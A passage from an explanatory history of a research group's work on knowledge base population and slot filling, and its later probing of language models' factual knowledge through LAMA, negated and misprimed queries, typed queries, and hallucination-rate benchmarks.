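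Joint training raised micro F1 only from 21.76 to 22.17, probably mainly because the pipeline already used types to select candidates. For example, it never passed the classifier a date as a possible founder, so the most obvious confusions could not occur. The pipeline's six types were also much coarser than the 102 in the Freebase experiment. The CRF gained more in macro F1, which suggests that types help most with rare slots.

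Fixed types lowered precision from 29.60 to 20.02. The slot in the query determines these types, so they suggest the expected relation without adding any evidence from the sentence. This may have led the network to accept too many candidates.

### Where the answers were lost

The official Munich entry came third in 2015. Its best run also included recurrent neural networks, which process a sentence word by word. They added about 1.5 points.

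| Rank | Team | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stanford | 31.06 |
| 2 | Ghent | 22.38 |
| 3 | Munich (CIS) | 21.21 |
| 4 | UMass | 17.20 |
| 5 | University of Washington | 16.44 |
| | Median | 15.32 |

The later score of 22.17 nearly matches Ghent's, but it is the best of eight configurations tried on the 2015 queries after the evaluation. Ghent also used distant supervision. Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues explain in *Ghent University* that a person checked the features their first classifier relied on most, and that they kept only the training sentences that contained an approved feature.

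Adel and Schütze traced how many correct answers to the first step of the queries survived each component. Document search found 78.82% of them. Keeping only 100 documents cost almost 5 points, and selecting sentences cost another 7. By the time the candidates reached the classifier, recall was down to 59.64%. Even a perfect classifier, with a precision of 1, could not have exceeded

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5964 / (1 + 0.5964) ≈ 0.7472

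or 74.72 on a scale of 100. The actual system with joint training had a recall of 27.84% on the first step, so the classifier and the thresholds rejected more than half of the correct answers that reached them. Aliases mattered more than coreference at the sentence stage. Without aliases, recall before classification would have been 53.69%, and without coreference 56.23%.

Adel and Schütze also examined 120 wrong answers from the official evaluation. The classifier caused 61% of them. Candidate extraction caused 21%, mostly because the named entity recogniser had assigned the wrong type. Aliases caused 9%. For example, the system matched "NL" to the company Nest Labs when it stood for baseball's National League. Entity linking caused 2%, and the remaining 7% had no clear single source.

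Long sentences with several relations caused the most trouble for the classifier. One sentence reported that the rifle designer Mikhail Kalashnikov had died in Izhevsk, a town 1,300 km east of Moscow. The system recognised "died in" but connected it to the wrong city, returning Moscow as his place of death.

### Did training data explain Stanford's lead?

Adel and Schütze suspected that Stanford won mainly because crowd workers had labelled its training data. But Stanford's own paper, *Bootstrapped Self Training for Knowledge Base Population* by Angeli, Zhong and colleagues, describes training data that came largely from hand-written patterns and an open information extraction system. The team ran these on the whole collection and used 41,000 of the extractions as positive examples. Human labels made up only part of the data, and most of those came from the set the Munich group had also used.

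Stanford also searched differently, storing every sentence and every entity mention in a database, which avoided the losses from document search. Its lead seems to have come mostly from the second step of the queries. In preliminary results, its high-recall run scored 29.5 on the first step and 22.8 on the second, compared with 28.08 and 8.31 for Munich's best official run. The two sets of figures may rest on different scoring rules, which can change a score substantially. *Cold Start Knowledge Base Population with the Knowledge Resolver System* (Chalupsky, 2015) reports F1 scores of 9.38 and 5.17 for a single run under two official measures.

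Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017), who included members of the winning Stanford team, ran a more direct test in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*. They paid crowd workers to label 119,474 examples with the TAC relations or with "no relation", and called the dataset TACRED. They also built a new recurrent network whose attention weights each word by its meaning and its distance from the two entities. They then replaced the trained classifier in Stanford's 2015 pipeline and left the rest, including the patterns, unchanged.

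| Classifier | Training data | F1, first step | F1, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (2015 system) | 2 million bootstrapped examples | 29.7 | 22.2 |
| Logistic regression | TACRED | 30.7 | 20.6 |
| Position-aware network | TACRED | 35.3 | 26.7 |

The 2015 system scores 22.2 here instead of the official 31.06, so these scores can be compared only with each other. Human labels alone raised the old classifier's score by one point on the first step but lowered it by 1.6 points overall. The large gain came from training the new network on the new data. Zhang and colleagues did not train that network on the old data, so its score of 26.7 could be due more to its design or more to the labels.

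Other results in the same paper support Adel and Schütze's view to some extent. On TACRED's test sentences, even a plain CNN beat logistic regression, by 59.2 to 57.5. On the Munich benchmark, where the training labels were noisier, the CNN scored slightly below the SVM. The two comparisons use different classifiers, but the contrast suggests that neural networks benefit more from clean labels.

The number of negative examples also affected results. In TACRED, 78.7% of the examples express no relation. When Zhang and colleagues used only a fifth of these negatives, roughly as many as the positives, F1 over both steps was about 10 points lower. Adel and Schütze had trained their single CNN for all slots on equal numbers of negatives and positives because that worked best on their benchmark. In a real pipeline, where most candidates are wrong, this choice may have lowered their score more than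 the errors in their labels did.

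## From filling knowledge bases to testing what language models know

FIGMENT, the group's typing system, predicts an entity's types from its vector. If the types are already known, the same experiment tests the vector, because a classifier can predict the types only if the vector contains information about them. Researchers call such tests of a trained model probing, and they are the most direct link between the group's work on knowledge bases and its later work on language models.

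### Entity types as a test of embeddings

The usual test of embeddings in 2016 was whether words that people consider similar have vectors that are close together. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016) argued in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* that this test hides too much, because a word has many properties and each takes up only a small part of its vector. For example, Obama is a politician, an author and an award winner, but the entity with the nearest vector may share only one of these types.

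They first argued this using artificial languages, in which they could control every property. In one language, all nouns and adjectives were masculine or feminine. A classifier trained on the nouns' vectors identified the gender of every adjective correctly with all six kinds of embedding they tried. The nearest neighbour, however, had the wrong gender in 25% of cases for one kind of embedding and 29% for another. In another language, some words had two meanings. Word2vec's vectors still revealed the rarer meaning almost perfectly when the other was three times as common, but vectors based on counts of neighbouring words had lost it completely before the ratio reached two to one.

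Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze then turned to real text and FIGMENT's 102 types. They compared a classifier with a simpler method that copied all the types of the nearest training entity. Word2vec's embeddings scored 64.5 with the classifier and 57.1 with the nearest neighbour, while a variant that takes word order into account scored 66.2 and 52.8, so which embedding is better depends on the test. For frequent entities, however, word2vec's embeddings scored slightly higher with the nearest neighbour (71.5) than with the classifier (69.9).

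*Probing for Semantic Classes* (Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to ambiguous words such as "apple", whose single vector has to represent both a fruit and a company. Wikipedia's links show which meaning a writer intended, so the researchers used them to label words with 34 broad classes from the type set that FIGMENT had used. They left out narrower types such as "author" because every mention of Karl Marx would have counted as an example of both "author" and "politician", a familiar problem in distant supervision.

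With ordinary word vectors, their best classifier reached an F1 of about 0.80, compared with 0.27 for random guessing. Training a separate vector for each meaning and adding these up with equal weights raised F1 to 0.84. The main problem is that rare meanings contribute little to an ordinary word vector, much as Obama's books barely affect his entity vector. Recall fell sharply for meanings that made up less than 30% of a word's occurrences. Having to hold several meanings in one vector matters less, because the equal-weight sum is also a single vector.

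Giving rare meanings more weight did not improve performance on five practical tasks. In one, it led a classifier to label "Friday" a location because the word occurs in the place name Friday Mountain. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues concluded that common benchmarks rarely require rare meanings.

### From a slot to a cloze query

BERT learned by filling in masked words in Wikipedia articles and books. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned this exercise into a test of factual knowledge. They wrote one sentence template for each relation, so the "place of birth" slot for Dante became the cloze query "Dante was born in ___". The answer is correct if the model ranks "Florence" above every other word. The model gets no further training and no supporting text.

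Their benchmark is called LAMA, for "language model analysis". Its largest part has 34,039 facts from Wikidata, covering 41 relations. The score is the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the correct answer first, averaged over the relations. To keep the test simple, they used only single-word answers that are in the models' vocabularies.

Petroni and colleagues presented cloze queries as a possible alternative to pipelines like those built for TAC, where errors accumulate from one component to the next. For comparison, they ran an existing relation extraction system on Wikipedia sentences known to express the facts, so the system did not have to find the sentences itself. One version linked entities by matching their names exactly. The other used an "oracle", with which an answer could count as correct even if the system had extracted the relation for the wrong subject.

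| System | All relations | One-to-one | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 22.0 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
| Relation extraction, exact names | 6.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Relation extraction, oracle | 33.8 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 36.7 |
| BERT-large | 32.3 | 74.5 | 34.2 | 24.3 |

BERT almost matched the oracle version overall, even though it had received no sentences about the facts. Its best result came from only two one-to-one relations, including "capital of". For many-to-many relations, which are the most similar to TAC's list slots, it was barely better than always giving the most common answer. We can learn little about the Munich pipeline from this comparison, since Petroni and colleagues tested a different extraction system on different facts. They also cautioned that BERT might have learned which names occur together without "understanding" the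 sentences.

### Guessing from names

Schütze's group responded about two months later with *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019). They noticed that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Guesses based on how a name sounds are often right, so they raise the score on LAMA even if the model has stored nothing about the person.

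To measure the effect, they deleted questions with helpful names. One filter removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. For questions about people, such as Jean Marais, they prompted BERT for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, then did the same for "Marais". They deleted the original question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either name. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

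The score of BERT's smaller version fell from 29.2 to 20.2. This drop alone is weak evidence, because the filter for people relies on BERT's own associations and so tends to remove questions that BERT gets right. Poerner and colleagues had a better comparison, in which they replaced the name in the query with an entity vector trained on Wikipedia. To make this vector usable for BERT, they learned a matrix W from the words that both vocabularies share, by minimising

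Σ ‖W v(x) − b(x)‖²

Here v(x) is the Wikipedia vector of a word x and b(x) is its BERT vector. The Wikipedia vectors for words and entities share a space, so W can convert entity vectors too. With the entity vector in place of the name, the score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2, so the remaining questions were hardly more difficult for a model that was not given the names. With both the name and the vector, the scores were 36.2 and 31.1.

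Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, by contrast, had treated names as useful evidence of an entity's type. The two views are compatible because a typing system should make the best guess from any available evidence, whereas LAMA was meant to measure which facts a model has stored.

### Negation and distraction

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) tested the same facts with altered queries. When they inserted "not", the answers often stayed the same. The larger BERT model completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Its top answer was unchanged for 54.2% of the queries on many-to-many relations and 22.7% of those on one-to-one relations. ELMo, an older language model, did worse, with up to 89.4% of its top answers unchanged.

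They suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, so they trained a new BERT model on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen but completed only about 20% of new ones correctly. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified all new sentences correctly. BERT's design can therefore handle negation, at least in this small artificial language, but the model did not learn to do so by filling in blanks.

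They also put a misleading word in front of queries that the larger model had answered correctly. It completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota", but "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___" with "Microsoft". On many-to-one relations, a random word lowered precision from 100% to 77.9%, and a wrong answer that the model had ranked highly lowered it to 40.1%. The second test is close to a worst case, and few people would write such a query, but a fact in a knowledge base doesn't change when someone mentions another company first. Even with 20 neutral sentences between the misleading word and the query, precision was only 58.8%.

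*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review of the field, cites both of the group's papers as evidence of weaknesses that the original LAMA queries had not revealed.

### Restricting answers to the right type

"Dante was born in ___" can be completed with a city or a year. English BERT usually predicted cities for this template, while the multilingual version predicted years. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, translated the benchmark into 53 languages and avoided this problem by letting the model choose only from a list of candidates. If t is the query, V the model's whole vocabulary and C the list for the relation, the two kinds of query are

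untyped answer = the w in V with the highest p(w | t)

typed answer = the c in C with the highest p(c | t)

Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of ___" with "fashion" at a probability of 0.30, "France" at 0.25 and "Italy" at 0.05. The untyped answer is "fashion", which counts as wrong. If C contains only countries, the answer is "France", even though the model's probabilities have not changed.

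The restriction raises scores considerably. For answers that the model's vocabulary splits into several pieces, such as French "Hambourg", the average score across all languages rose from 3% to 17%. The smaller English BERT model scored 31.1 in the untyped test by Petroni and colleagues and 39.6 in a later typed test on nearly the same facts.

Even with typed queries, the answers depended on the query language. In 32 of the 53 languages, multilingual BERT scored less than 60% of what it scored in English on the same facts. For queries about where something was created, its most common answer was Italy in Italian and Germany in German. When Kassner and colleagues chose the most common answer across languages, the score rose from 35.0 for English queries to 41.1.

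The list of candidates resembles the type filter in the Munich slot filling pipeline, since both limit the choice to answers of the expected type. But the pipeline had to find its candidates in text and assign their types automatically. Kassner and colleagues took theirs from the benchmark's answers for each relation, so the correct answer was always on the list.

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, used typed queries to test how much BERT contributes once the type is given. They compared it with fastText, the program that had produced the word vectors for FIGMENT's entity names. For each query, they chose the candidate whose fastText vector was most similar to the subject's. This method ignores the relation, so given "Paris" and a list of countries, it picks the same country whatever the question is.

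| Method | Vocabulary | LAMA | Unhelpful names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | – | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| BERT | 30,000 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText | 30,000 (BERT's) | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| fastText | 250,000 | 37.7 | 29.0 |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2 | 33.4 |

With a large enough vocabulary, fastText beat BERT and took 0.3% as much energy to train. Dufter and colleagues suggest that BERT may also answer such queries mainly by association between names. The scores alone cannot prove this, because different methods can reach similar scores, and these two made different mistakes. BERT gave Microsoft as Steve Jobs's employer, while fastText correctly gave Apple. But fastText also gave Apple for Grady Booch, whose employer BERT correctly gave as IBM. On average, BERT gave 85 different answers per relation, compared with 119 for fastText.

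The fastText model was larger than BERT, with 300 million parameters (a million vectors of 300 numbers each) to BERT's 110 million. It also depended completely on the list of candidates, whereas BERT can often infer the right type of answer from the query. Still, the result is a serious objection to treating a good LAMA score as proof of stored facts, since a method that ignores the question can score just as well.

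### How much continuity was there?

The link between entity typing and the probing of embeddings is well documented. Yaghoobzadeh led both probing papers. The 2016 paper used FIGMENT's data, and the 2019 paper used the same set of types and described the 2015 typing task as an early form of probing.

The link to the papers on LAMA is weaker. Schütze co-authored all of them, but Poerner, Kassner and Dufter had not written the typing and slot filling papers, and they used a benchmark from outside the group. The two papers on typed queries mention that an entity typing system could supply the candidates, but add that this is beyond their scope. Dufter and colleagues cite the 2018 article on FIGMENT for this idea, and Kassner and colleagues cite the 2016 probing paper. *E-BERT* cites none of the group's typing or slot filling papers, although Poerner and colleagues also tested their model on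 relation classification and entity linking.

The 2019 probing paper and both 2021 papers also acknowledge the same European Research Council grant, NonSequeToR (number 740516), while the 2016 paper had German funding. The shared grant shows that the same project funded the three later papers, but it doesn't show that one paper led to the next.

Sebastian Riedel, the last author of the 2019 paper that introduced LAMA, *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, had been the second examiner of Adel's Munich thesis in 2018. This is only weak evidence that the thesis influenced LAMA. Riedel had published on relation extraction since at least 2010 and would have known about slot filling without it. The paper cites the overview of the 2014 TAC slot filling task but nothing by Schütze's group.

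On this evidence, the LAMA benchmark directly prompted the group's criticism, though the group's experience with knowledge bases may have shaped it. The resemblance between typed queries and type filters could also have arisen independently, since anyone who wants a city as an answer has a reason to exclude years.

### The missing supporting sentence

TAC had required a supporting passage for every answer, but a cloze query returns only a word. If the answer is "Florence", nobody can tell whether the model learned this from a sentence about Dante or guessed it from his Italian name. The group therefore needed indirect methods, such as deleting names that hinted at the answer, to find out where correct answers came from.

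A slot filling system could also leave a slot empty if no candidate scored above the threshold, whereas LAMA always takes the top-ranked word. Kassner and Schütze considered LAMA's forced choice a key problem and found no single threshold on BERT's probabilities that separated valid answers from invalid ones. Adel's thesis had included a chapter on detecting uncertain statements in text and applied the method to slot filling, so that a system could treat a rumour differently from a plain statement.

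LAMA dropped other TAC requirements too. Its cloze queries identify an entity only by name, so unlike TAC's queries, they cannot distinguish namesakes. LAMA also tests one answer at a time, even where TAC would have required a complete list. The purpose changed too, because LAMA's facts are already in Wikidata and answering every query correctly would add nothing to it.

*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), by a team that again included Petroni and Riedel, added passages to LAMA's queries and measured how the predictions changed. With a passage, readers can again check an answer against a text, although the model may still have drawn the answer from its parameters.

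### Stored facts in 2025 and 2026

Schütze's group has since returned to storing facts explicitly. In 2024, Ali Modarressi, Schütze and others first described MemLLM, a language model with a separate memory. The model writes facts to the memory as it reads, storing each as a triple of two entities and a relation, and can look them up when it generates text. This is close to the old aim of filling a knowledge base from text, except that the language model now extracts the facts itself. People can inspect or correct a triple in the memory much more easily than a fact spread over a network's parameters.

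The group has also looked for relations inside those parameters. In 2025, Yihong Liu, Schütze and others identified neurons in the Llama 2 models that were especially active for particular relations. Switching off the neurons for one relation made the models worse at completing facts with that relation. Some neurons were active for several relations, though, and switching off those for one relation sometimes improved the answers for another. Unlike Freebase, therefore, a language model does not store each relation in a separate place.

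Outside the group, Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues built a knowledge base, GPTKB, from a language model's output rather than from documents. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for facts about one entity, then about the entities named in its answers, and so on. GPTKB contains about 100 million triples on 2.9 million entities, far more than cloze queries had covered. Because the triples come from a model, each one still needs checking against a source.

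Current models can decline to answer, which BERT could not do in LAMA, but they differ widely in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. In late October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort setting. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

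These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, it gives about 24 wrong answers and declines about 16 times, so its precision, in TAC's sense, is 60/84, or about 0.71. At a rate of 4%, it gives only one or two wrong answers, and its precision is about 0.97.
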